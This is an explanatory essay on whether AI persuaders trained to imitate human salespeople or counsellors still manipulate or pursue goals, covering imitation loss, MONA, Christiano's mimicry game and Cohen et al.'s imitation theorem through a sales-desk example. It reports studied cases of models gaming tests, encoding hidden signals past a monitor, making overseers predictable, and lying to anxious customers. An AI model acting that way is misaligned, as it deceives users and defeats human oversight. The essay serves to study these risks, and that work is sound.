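# Does an AI that imitates skilled human persuaders learn to manipulate and to pursue goals?

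## Imitation, persuasion and manipulation: what is in dispute

Counsellors, teachers, negotiators and salespeople work by changing what other people believe, want or do. AI systems now do some of this work. Most of them run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a conversation. A developer who wants such a model to influence people well can train it on the effect it has on them or have it copy humans who are already good at the job. Researchers disagree about whether copying is safer.

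The benefit of some influence can be judged only over months. A smoker who quits after one good conversation may be smoking again three weeks later. The result that matters is whether they are still not smoking after six months, but a training method that scores each reply by its immediate effect gives no credit for that. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that if some form of influence takes at least N steps, a system whose training looks fewer than N steps ahead cannot carry it out during training. Their examples are teaching someone a complex concept and manipulating someone's preferences, so a short horizon prevents both good and bad kinds of slow influence.

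Immediate scores can also mislead. *Can active learning techniques simultaneously develop students' hard and soft skills?* describes research in which students got better grades when they worked through material actively but believed they were learning less, because they took the mental effort as a sign of poor learning. An AI tutor trained on these students' ratings would drift towards lecturing. But in the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more from the active sessions.

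Waiting to score the long-run result may not fix this, because a system rewarded for changing a person is rewarded for whatever produces the change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat more healthily. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than endless encouragement to eat well, so she ends up content with the habits she wanted to break.

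Copying experts looks like a way around this problem. A good counsellor already has a sense of which remarks today will help a patient in three months, so a system that reproduces those remarks may help the patient without being rewarded for the patient's outcome. Researchers at Dartmouth built a therapy chatbot, Therabot, this way. Psychiatric News (2025) reported that it learned from simulated sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, developed by a team that included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist. The trial enrolled 210 adults and gave 106 of them access to the chatbot. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms among users with depression fell by 51% on average. The trial tested the whole product, so it did not measure how much the copying contributed to this result.

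There is some evidence from commerce that a model can spread practitioners' skill. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled workers gained 34%, while the most experienced gained little. The study offers suggestive evidence that the assistant passed on the practices of the most able workers, though humans still handled the conversations with customers.

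### Three ways to train a persuader

Imitation learning trains a system to produce the actions a demonstrator took in the same situations. The demonstrator is the person or system whose recorded behaviour supplies the examples. A practitioner is a demonstrator whose skilled work is to influence people, and the imitator is the trained system. In the simplest form, the training data are pairs of a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that the demonstrator took in it. Training adjusts the system to minimise $-\log p(a \mid s)$ across all the pairs, which means giving the recorded actions a high probability. For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the procedure is usually called supervised fine-tuning.

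Imitation in this sense means predicting what a human would do, as in Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. It is very common. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that translation systems copy human translators and object-recognition systems copy human labellers, though few people describe them that way. An imitator gets the same score for reproducing a counsellor's remark whether the remark helped or harmed the patient, because the score doesn't depend on what happened after the action.

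Outcome optimisation trains a system on the results of its actions, such as a sale or a changed opinion. The standard method is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards whatever earned more. At each step $t$ it learns to maximise the expected value of

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma$ close to 1, a sale at the end of a call strengthens the remarks that led up to it, honest or not. Where real results are slow to collect, a reward model can stand in for them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained one to predict how far each reply would shift a person's political opinion, and used it to choose among candidate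 replies.

Myopic training scores each action when the system takes it and gives no credit for what the action later causes. In the formula, $\gamma$ is 0, so only $r_t$ remains. This brings back the smoker's problem, unless the immediate score already includes somebody's judgement about the future. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses such a score. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without looking at what it actually led to.

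In one of their experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass, so it earned a high measured reward even though its code did badly on separate, better tests. MONA did not reward the first step for success at the second, and the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the application from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the right answer in the data, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the summary's tone, which the monitor missed, but training with MONA did not. The hidden signal came back when Farquhar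 and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of letting a fixed model finish the task.

MONA does not prevent all manipulation. A single flattering reply can still win approval, and the system still has an incentive to make its overseer think well of an action. Clickbait is a similar case in Carroll and colleagues' analysis, because it is rewarded immediately and a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, Daniel Filan raised a further objection that goes back to the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer who approves the first paragraph of a book has to imagine the finished book, and if the overseer imagines it wrongly, approval will still reward a bad long-term plan.

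MONA relies on an overseer to forecast an action's effects months ahead, while imitation learning relies on forecasts the practitioner has already made. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can outperform imitation. This is plausible because an overseer can approve of an action that no demonstrator ever took. Like MONA, the usual form of imitation learning is myopic, since it scores each predicted action immediately, although some imitation algorithms instead reward resemblance over a whole sequence of actions. Myopic training does not necessarily produce a short-sighted system. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained only to predict the next fragment of text still write coherent paragraphs. Much of the dispute concerns this difference between how training scores actions and how the trained system chooses them.

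### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits the person's reasoning, usually covertly. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulative persuasion, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session, and anyone who imitates the whole session will copy the shaming along with the evidence.

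A method can be manipulative even when its result is good. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. They find process harm in manipulation but not in rational persuasion, while either can cause outcome harm; sound advice about diet, for example, may end in an eating disorder. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured process and outcome separately in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Counting sales or recovered patients is therefore a poor way to find out whether a system manipulates.

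Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the competing definitions by four features:

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward, or lowers its error, during training.
- **Intent.** A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective.
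- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** The person ends up worse off, though deciding what counts as worse means making a value judgement.

Covertness, harm and intent are each problematic as requirements for manipulation. The 2023 paper tends to treat covertness as necessary, because someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) offers the guilt trip as a counterexample, since it can work on a person who sees exactly what is going on. Requiring harm is awkward because some manipulation seems to benefit its target. Whether manipulation needs intent is also disputed, and this matters a good deal for a system that may only be repeating what it has read.

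The term "incentive" needs the most care, because the case for imitation depends on it. People who say that an imitator has no incentive to manipulate usually mean that it gains nothing from the effect on the listener. The same imitator can still have an incentive to reproduce manipulation under the definition above. If its demonstrations contain manipulation, leaving it out would increase the imitator's error.

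Recent measurements suggest that a model skilled at honest argument may still refuse to manipulate. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 among the top two models on four of five tests of rational persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. This is partly because some of the more capable models refuse manipulative tasks. In one of the manipulation tests, the model is told to argue for a false claim. When only the attempts where it did so are counted, the ranking follows general capability, so the low scores on this test at least seem to reflect refusal more than inability.

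### The sales desk

Suppose a company records every call its sales desk makes. On 80% of the calls, the salesperson explains the product plainly, and 10% of those calls end in a sale. On the other 20%, the salesperson creates false urgency by falsely telling the customer that the price goes up at midnight, and 30% of those calls end in a sale. Assume the customers in both groups are alike, so the tactic accounts for the difference in sales rates.

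False urgency, such as a salesperson's fake deadline, is manipulation on almost any definition. It misrepresents a fact and exploits the common tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The customer does not know the deadline is fake, and the salesperson lies for personal gain.

Now the company trains a language model on the recordings, by imitation alone. If the model tells a customer that the price goes up at midnight, the customer hears the same sentence and runs the same risk of a bad purchase, so the covertness and the harm remain. It is less clear whether the incentive and the intent remain. The answer could also depend on which recordings the company uses, since keeping only the calls that ended in a sale would raise the share that use false urgency.

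### Three views and two questions

One view is that imitation removes the incentive to manipulate, because training never scores the system on how its words affect people. A second is that an imitator will manipulate because the people it imitates did, whatever its incentives. A third is that an accurate enough imitator of someone pursuing a goal will pursue that goal itself, because choosing actions for their results is part of the behavior it has to reproduce.

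The two objections concern separate questions, whether a system copies manipulative behaviour and whether it copies the pursuit of a goal. A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because of the results it expects from them, and changes them when a different route leads to the same result. Suppose one imitator of the sales desk uses false urgency on one call in five because that is the rate in the recordings, and keeps to that rate long after customers have stopped believing in the deadline. It has copied manipulation without copying a goal. Suppose another learned from recordings with every urgent call removed. It only ever explains the product, but it has copied the pursuit of a goal, because it picks each explanation for its chance of closing the sale and drops any that stops working. It has not yet manipulated anyone, but if customers stop responding to explanations altogether,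 it has a reason to invent the midnight deadline for itself.

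## The view that imitation removes the incentive to manipulate

Defenders of imitation argue that if the training score does not measure what happens to the listener, training cannot favour a remark because of its effect on the listener.

### The imitation loss and expected reward

Given $N$ recorded pairs of a situation $s_i$ and an action $a_i$, imitation learning adjusts the system's parameters, written $\theta$, to make the imitation loss as small as possible:

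$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

This is minus the average log-probability that the system gives to the demonstrator's actions. Outcome optimisation adjusts the same parameters to make expected reward as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad a_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

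Here $P$ describes the listener by giving the probability of each next situation $s_{t+1}$ after the system says $a_t$. What the system says therefore affects the replies it gets and the rewards that follow. The imitation loss contains neither $P$ nor $r$. The recorded situations include what customers said to a human salesperson, but they said it before training began, so nothing the system says can change it.

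The difference also appears in the direction in which each method moves the parameters:

$$-\nabla L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\nabla \log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i), \qquad \nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_t\,\nabla \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Imitation learning raises the probability of every action the demonstrator took, with equal weight. Outcome optimisation adjusts the probability of actions the system itself tried, and weights each by $R_t$, the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. The listener's reaction affects training through that weight.

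At the sales desk, let $q$ be the share of calls on which the trained model uses the fake midnight deadline. Its imitation loss is $-0.8\log(1-q) - 0.2\log q$, which is smallest at $q = 0.2$, the salespeople's own rate. Its expected number of sales per call is $0.1(1-q) + 0.3q$, which is largest at $q = 1$. A model that used the deadline on half its calls would close 20% of them instead of 14%, but imitation learning would still penalize it, because its loss would be 0.69 instead of the minimum 0.50. If customers became more gullible and 90% of calls with the deadline ended in a sale, the best imitator would still use the deadline on 20% of its calls, as long as the recordings showed it at that rate.

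The same loss grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0, so training also penalizes the model for dropping the tactic. The defenders' claim is therefore best read as the narrower claim that imitation gives the system no incentive to manipulate more often than its demonstrators did, or in ways they never tried.

Outcome optimisation can find tactics that no salesperson has thought of. Imitation training always penalises such tactics, but the penalty depends on how often the model uses them, not on how much harm they do. If a model moves a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its probability from the recorded actions to something no demonstrator did, its imitation loss rises by $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, which is roughly $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. A new remark with a probability of one in a thousand therefore adds about 0.001 to the loss, whether it is a clumsy joke or a threat.

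*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, applies similar reasoning to AI systems that help to train or check other AI systems. It rates both the incentive to exploit such a helper and the overall risk of exploitation as high when a model learns by reinforcement from a reward model. When a model learns by imitation, the essay rates the incentive as low and the overall risk as low to medium, because the model is trained only to match the recorded data. The essay presents these ratings as subjective. In imitation learning, the nearest equivalent to gaming the score would be overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning the general pattern, and the essay treats that as a fairly benign failure.

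In persuasion, for example, training a system to score well on Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model would reward any reply that moved political opinions, including a dishonest one, and any reply whose effect the reward model overestimated. Training it to copy political canvassers would not reward either kind of reply. According to the essay, the drawback is that imitation tops out at around human performance.

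### An overseer who never judges the answer

Training an AI on an overseer's approval, as MONA does, removes less of the incentive to manipulate than training it to imitate. Richard Ngo argued that myopic training does not stop a system from manipulating its supervisor. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, offered imitation as a counterexample.

In Hubinger's argument, the overseer under approval reads the system's answer and then scores it, so an answer can score higher by flattering or misleading the overseer. Under imitation, the overseer writes their own answer, and a fixed formula measures how far the system's answer is from it. The overseer may think hard about which answer of their own will work best in the long run, but they never estimate how effective the system's answer would be. The consequences of a manipulative answer therefore don't raise its score, and it scores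 well only if the overseer would have given the same answer.

The scheme Hubinger had in mind is imitative amplification, in which a model learns to copy a human who can put sub-questions to copies of the model. It is meant to produce better answers than an unaided human could give, while still scoring the model only on how closely it matches the human. Ngo proposed turning the scheme into ordinary reinforcement learning by having the human evaluate the model's output, but Hubinger thought this changed it from imitation into approval. That distinction holds for the training score, but other researchers in the discussion doubted that training alone could ensure that the model's reasoning would also be only about matching the human.

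Paul Christiano had described a related arrangement in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. It addresses the problem that an AI system may be good enough to manipulate its user but not good enough to imitate them. Christiano proposed a game with three players. Hugh is a human who carries out some task. Arthur is an AI system that tries to produce work that looks like Hugh's. Eva, another AI system, tries to tell whose work is whose. Hugh has to complete the task every time, but he also tries to make his work look like Arthur's, so he looks for ways of doing the task that Arthur can copy.

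A counsellor playing Hugh might be used to reading a patient's face. If Arthur works only through text, Eva could tell the two apart, so the counsellor would have to find a way to help the patient through text alone. Christiano calls what both Hugh and Arthur can do their "intersection", and it may be much smaller than what either can do alone. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, their intersection includes no way of moving.

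Arthur gains when Eva mistakes his work for Hugh's, and he never receives a score for completing the task. Only Hugh chooses actions for their results in the world. Christiano thought this made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Eva adds some protection. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she can attribute it to Arthur.

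This version of the view is the most attractive for anyone who wants an AI counsellor, since a human counsellor still does the thinking about the patient's future. But it protects the listener only from Arthur's optimisation, not from Hugh's. If Hugh were a salesperson on commission, he would choose his words to close sales, and Eva would have no reason to treat a fake deadline as a sign of Arthur's work, since Hugh uses fake deadlines too.

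### Fixed recordings and live conversations

The imitation loss covers only the situations in the recordings, but once the system is in use, its own words help create the situations it meets. It might puzzle a customer with an odd remark that no salesperson would make. No recording shows a salesperson recovering from that remark, so the system's next reply is more likely to go wrong too. This mismatch between training situations and those met in use is called distribution shift.

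*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) reviews earlier work on how fast such errors build up. If an imitator errs at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per action in situations the demonstrator encounters, the bound on its errors in the situations its own actions lead to can grow to $T^2\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the number of actions in an episode. For a conversation of 20 remarks and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 0.4. A better training procedure lowers the bound to $T\varepsilon$, here 0.02, if mistakes are roughly recoverable.

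All these earlier guarantees assume that the situation can be restarted, as it could if a driving system got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a software company's sales representative who emails clients. The representative can't restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients need.

Their answer is an imitator that keeps learning while it acts. It starts with a large collection of candidate models of the demonstrator, gives each a weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it takes seriously only the models with enough weight, and a number $\alpha$ sets how much is enough. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it:

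$$\pi_i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \text{top models}} \pi'(a \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the history so far. Because these are minimums, they usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose the imitator still considers two models of the sales desk plausible. In one, salespeople use the fake deadline on 20% of calls, and in the other they never use it. The lower of the two probabilities is 0 for the deadline and 0.8 for the plain explanation, so the imitator explains the product plainly on 80% of calls and hands the other 20% to a human. It will not lie to a customer as long as it seriously doubts that a salesperson would.

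In a toy simulation, Cohen and colleagues had such an imitator take over from a travel agent who chose restaurant features for three fussy clients. A client would quit once the choices showed clearly enough that someone had misjudged their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs, it asked the agent for help an average of 487 times per run, out of roughly 12,300 requests, and no client ever quit.

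### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem compares two worlds. In one the demonstrator acts the whole time, and in the other the imitator acts and sometimes asks for help. Let $B$ be any bad event that can happen within the first $t$ steps, and let $P_d(B)$ be its probability in the demonstrator's world. If $P_d(B)$ is small enough, then the event's probability in the imitator's world is small too. In symbols,

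$$P_i(B \cap E) \le \frac{t^2 c}{\left(\log\frac{t^2 c}{27\,P_d(B)} - 3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}c^{1/3}}{3\,P_d(B)^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}, \qquad c = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions, and $w$ is the imitator's initial weight on the true model of the demonstrator. $E$ is the event that the true model always stays among those the imitator considers plausible, which has probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $P_d(B)$ does, but only about as fast as one over the cube of a logarithm.

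Because of that slow rate, the bound is weak even in a very easy case with two actions, 100 steps, $w = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. It drops below 1, and so begins to rule anything out, only for events with a probability below about $10^{-7400}$ in the demonstrator's world. Even then, there is a chance of up to $\alpha/w$, here 10%, that the imitator loses track of the true model. Lowering $\alpha$ reduces this chance but makes $c$ larger and the bound looser. The theorem is best taken as a proof that such an imitator can exist in a world without restarts, and the toy simulation as a hint that behaviour in practice may be far better than the worst case.

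The result also rests on several assumptions:

- **The true demonstrator is among the candidate models.** Cohen and colleagues admit that this is infeasible in many settings, since any computational model of a person will differ from the person.
- **Someone has chosen $\alpha$ well.** This requires an estimate of $w$, and they have no general guidance to offer on how to get one.
- **The setting is fair.** The same action must have the same effect whoever chose it. A customer who becomes suspicious on learning that a machine is speaking breaks this condition.
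- **The imitator can always ask.** Its requests become rarer over time, but the right to make them never lapses.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not meet the last condition. If a company trains a language model once on recorded calls and then uses it on live calls, the model has no human to query, so the theorem does not cover it.

Even if every assumption held and the bound were tight, the theorem would have a more basic limit when applied to manipulation, because it concerns events that are unlikely when the demonstrator acts. When humans make all the calls at the sales desk, the chance that at least one of ten customers hears about the fake deadline is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, and the theorem does not make that chance any lower for the imitator. In another theorem in the same paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's choices converge on the demonstrator's, including any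 manipulative ones. In the two-model example, one urgent call from a salesperson eliminates the model in which salespeople never use the fake deadline, and from then on the imitator tells the lie on one call in five.

A high volume of calls makes this worse. Suppose salespeople threaten a customer on one call in 10,000, so rarely that a small sales team might go months without it happening. An exact imitator that handles a million calls will make about 100 threats. The theorem compares this with the same salespeople handling all million calls, which would also produce about 100 threats, but no company would ever have employed them to make that many calls.

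### Extinction and everyday manipulation

Cohen and Hutter, two of the theorem's three authors, later defended imitation without the special algorithm. The version published in *AI Magazine* in 2025 argues that an advanced imitation learner will probably neither take total control over humanity nor let it die out, because it will probably imitate humans well. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept everyone's extinction if they did. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one.

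Cohen and Hutter think this shifts the burden of proof. Training an imitator directs a great deal of optimisation at making it indistinguishable from humans, a target that is itself safe in this respect. In their view, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain in detail how so much optimisation could miss the target so badly. They spend most of the article replying to such explanations, including David Krueger's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments that an imitator would come to contain a dangerous planner.

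Cohen and Hutter's reply to the writer Gwern Branwen bears more directly on persuasion. In Branwen's scenario, a language model comes to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligence, and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the model would be imitating a human author, who can describe a character with a working plan but cannot write a plan that would work. By the same reasoning, an imitator told to play an irresistible persuader would produce the lines that a human writer imagines for such a person. Readers might find the character convincing without being persuaded of anything.

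The extinction argument relies on the fact that humans have never ended humanity. It does not carry over to ordinary manipulation, because humans manipulate each other every day. A system that tells a customer about a fake deadline accurately imitates a salesperson who does the same. The argument still gives some reason to doubt that an imitator would manipulate people in ways more extreme than anything humans have done, but it does not limit the combined effect of many ordinary conversations. A system could hold a million conversations at once, each like one a human might have had, and together they could sway an election in a way that no single canvasser could.

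In a reply to Cohen and Hutter on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer agrees that imitation learning is probably safe, but mainly because imitators are unlikely to become enormously powerful. The writer does not assume that humans with such power would refrain from tyranny. The writer adds that one can make almost any AI design safe by keeping it weak, so weakness alone is an unsound strategy. This seems right as a criticism of relying on human restraint, although the observation that no human has ever gained total control partly reflects human weakness. The point is more pressing for a persuader. Customers are fairly safe from an individual salesperson because the salesperson has limited time, patience and memory for what worked on whom. An imitator copies what salespeople say, but it need not share these limits.

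### How a reward for matching brings the incentive back

Everything so far has assumed that the system cannot affect the actions it has to match. Daniel Filan asked what happens when it can, in the comments under *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. A system that acts in the world while still learning to imitate might accept a poor score for a while to put people under surveillance or make them easier to predict, so that it could imitate them more accurately later.

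The answer Filan received depends on how the system is trained. With a fixed dataset, the plan fails for two reasons. The demonstrators didn't install cameras everywhere, so the imitation loss penalises doing so. Changing how people behave doesn't help either, because the system still has to match recordings made before it changed them. But if the developer uses reinforcement learning and rewards the system for doing whatever a human labeller chooses in the same situation, making the labeller predictable does raise the training score. Discovering this by trial and error would be hard, though a system that understood its own circumstances could quite probably do it.

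A system rewarded for matching a person's choices can score higher by making that person more predictable. Suppose it proposes a reply ten times a day, a salesperson separately chooses their own, and the system gets a point whenever the two agree. Salespeople vary their replies, so even an excellent predictor matches them only 40% of the time and averages 4 points a day. Now suppose the system can start the day with a message that persuades the salesperson to read from a script. That message scores nothing, because no salesperson would have written it, but the system then matches 95% of the remaining replies and averages $9 \times 0.95$, or about 8.6 points. The system could also frighten the customer into asking only about the price, which would leave the salesperson with fewer possible replies and make their choice easier to predict.

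Learning from new data is not enough to create this incentive. Cohen and colleagues' imitator learns throughout its life, but it picks each action according to what the demonstrator would probably do, not according to whether the action would make the demonstrator easier to predict later. The incentive arises when the system gives an action credit for later matches that the action made easier. If $\gamma$ is 0 in the example, the system makes an honest guess, because the guess has an expected score of 0.4 and the opening message scores 0. Hubinger saw the same danger in imitative amplification, where the human reads answers from copies of the model. A model that tried to lower its total loss across many episodes would give simpler answers to make its own task easier.

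Some imitation methods still make the system's reward depend on what the customer does. They run the system in live conversations and reward it when the whole conversation, including the customer's replies, resembles the recorded ones. Since 14% of the recorded calls ended in a sale, the system has an incentive to bring its own sales rate up to about 14%, by any means the comparison fails to detect. This incentive is weaker than a commission, because the system has no reason to exceed that rate. Too many sales would also look unlike the recordings.

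Christiano's game includes a precaution against Arthur influencing Hugh, the person he copies. Once Arthur is in regular use, the system occasionally pauses before carrying out one of his actions and calls Hugh in. Hugh studies the situation and chooses his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva then has to say which action is whose. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Arthur chooses each action to do well in that round alone, assuming the check will happen. He can't sway Hugh's choice with an action Hugh hasn't seen, and he gains nothing from making Hugh predictable in later rounds.

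These conditions would be hard to maintain at a working sales desk. Salespeople read the system's suggestions all day, so those suggestions will influence the calls they record next month. If the company retrains on those calls, each round of training still uses a fixed dataset and doesn't reward the model for having influenced it. But if the company also tries out several versions and keeps the one that best predicts what its staff say, it will tend to keep a version whose suggestions have made what they say more predictable.

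## The view that imitation copies the manipulation in its demonstrations

Removing the incentive to affect the listener does not remove manipulation already in the recordings, because the imitation loss penalises the model for leaving it out. Critics conclude that an AI that imitates people who manipulate will manipulate too. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, list three reasons why a language model might produce persuasive or deceptive text: its training text contained examples, its developers rewarded it for persuading people, or it was instructed to persuade. The critics' argument relies only on the first reason.

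### Matching the demonstrators' frequencies

In a given situation $s$, let $p(a \mid s)$ be how often the demonstrators took action $a$, and let $q(a \mid s)$ be the probability the model gives it. With plenty of recordings, the average imitation loss in that situation is

$$-\sum_a p(a \mid s)\log q(a \mid s) = H(p) + \sum_a p(a \mid s)\log\frac{p(a \mid s)}{q(a \mid s)}$$

The first term on the right, $H(p)$, measures how varied the demonstrators' behaviour was and does not depend on the model. The second term is zero when $q$ equals $p$ for every action and positive otherwise. Training therefore pushes the model towards taking each action as often as the demonstrators did.

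At the sales desk, the imitator would use the fake midnight deadline on about 20% of calls, or 200,000 in a million. At the sales rates assumed earlier, 60,000 of those 200,000 calls end in a sale. Of those 60,000 customers, 20,000 would have bought after a plain explanation, and the other 40,000 buy because of the lie. A system trained to maximise sales would tell the lie on all million calls, so choosing imitation still avoids 800,000 lies. Critics can accept this and still object to taking "no incentive to manipulate" to mean "no manipulation".

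An accurate imitator matches the salespeople's rate of lying in each kind of situation it can recognise, as well as overall. Suppose a fifth of callers sound anxious, and the salespeople use the deadline on 60% of calls with them and 10% of calls with everyone else. The overall rate is still 20%, but the imitator copies both rates, so 120,000 of its 200,000 lies go to anxious callers. It has learned to lie more often to anxious people, although nothing in its training rewarded it for exploiting anxiety.

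An imitator can also pick up the habits of one bad salesperson. If one person in a team of five uses the deadline on every call and the others never do, the deadline again appears in 20% of calls. Suppose the pushy salesperson opens 90% of calls by asking whether the customer makes the decisions at home, while the others open only 10% of theirs that way. The pushy salesperson then makes 69% of the calls that begin with this question, so an accurate imitator that opens with it will go on to use the deadline 69% of the time.

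Developers can change these rates after training through a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable replies. If we treat the deadline and the plain explanation as two whole replies to choose between, a temperature of 0.5 squares their probabilities and rescales them. The 10% rate for calm callers then drops to about 1%, while the 60% rate for anxious callers rises to 69%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most probable reply, so it never lies to calm callers and always lies to anxious ones. The total is again 200,000 lies.

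Real models will not match frequencies this neatly. A language model already has tendencies from the text it was first trained on, and training on a few thousand recorded calls may only move its behaviour part of the way towards the salespeople's. A threat made on one call in 10,000 may not appear in the recordings at all. Imitation approaches frequency matching as the data grows and the model becomes more capable, but a particular system could manipulate more or less often than the salespeople do.

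### Tactics that leave no mark in a transcript

A fake deadline is fairly easy to notice, but salespeople often steer customers in subtler ways. A salesperson may leave out the cheaper plan, ask "You'd want your family to be covered, wouldn't you?", or claim to have the same phone at home. The imitation loss measures how well a model predicts all of this text and has no separate term for honesty, so the model learns to ask a leading question the same way it learns to give the opening hours.

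The facts that make such remarks manipulative are usually not in the recording. A listener would need the price list to see that the salesperson left out the cheaper plan, and would need to know the salesperson to tell whether the friendly remark about the phone was true. Even the midnight deadline is a lie only because the price is not going up. The same sentence might be useful information in one recording and a lie in another, and a model that sees only the words will learn a single habit from both.

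People also find it hard to identify particular tactics from text. For *ChatbotManip* (2025), Contro, Deol and colleagues asked trained annotators to judge conversations between chatbots and simulated users. The annotators' agreement on whether a chatbot was being manipulative at all was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. It was only 0.36 for guilt-tripping and 0.24 for gaslighting, which the annotators took to mean making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator. Models can label far too much as manipulative. In *MentalManip* (2024), human readers checked 1,378 film dialogues that OpenAI's GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative and agreed about only 464. A developer who hopes to filter such tactics out of the recordings would start from judgements like these.

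An AI that copies the remarks people use to build rapport can also say false things about itself, even if those remarks were true of the people who first made them. Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, collected human ratings of about 900 short exchanges from nine sources. In some datasets commonly used to train dialogue systems, the raters thought a machine could not truthfully make 20–30% of the remarks, such as saying that a film made it cry.

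This weakens even the defenders' narrower claim that an imitator manipulates no more often than its demonstrators did. If salespeople truthfully say on 30% of calls that they use the product at home, the imitator will also say it on 30% of calls, and it will be false every time. The harm depends on whether the customer knows they are talking to a machine. If they think it is a person, they may trust the recommendation more, but if they know it is a machine, they will probably just find the remark odd.

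### The missing-context problem

Practitioners often act on information that is not in the recording. Suppose a client tells a counsellor that everything is fine and asks to skip next week's session. The counsellor remembers that this client relapsed the last time they skipped a session, and presses them to come. Another client makes the same request in the same words, and the counsellor agrees. An imitator given only the conversations has two different responses to the same situation and cannot tell which client needs which.

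Write $u$ for what only the counsellor knows, and $\pi(a \mid s, u)$ for how the counsellor acts on it. The imitator learns an average over the facts it cannot see:

$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_u p(u \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s, u)$$

Suppose 1,000 clients ask to skip a session and 100 of them have relapsed before. The counsellor presses 90 of those 100 and nobody else. The imitator learns to press 9% of clients, regardless of whether they have relapsed. Given the same 1,000 clients, it will press about 90, of whom about 9 have relapsed before and 81 have not. It will fail to press about 91 of the 100 clients at risk. The imitator presses as often as the counsellor did, but mostly the wrong people. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the 9% more precise.

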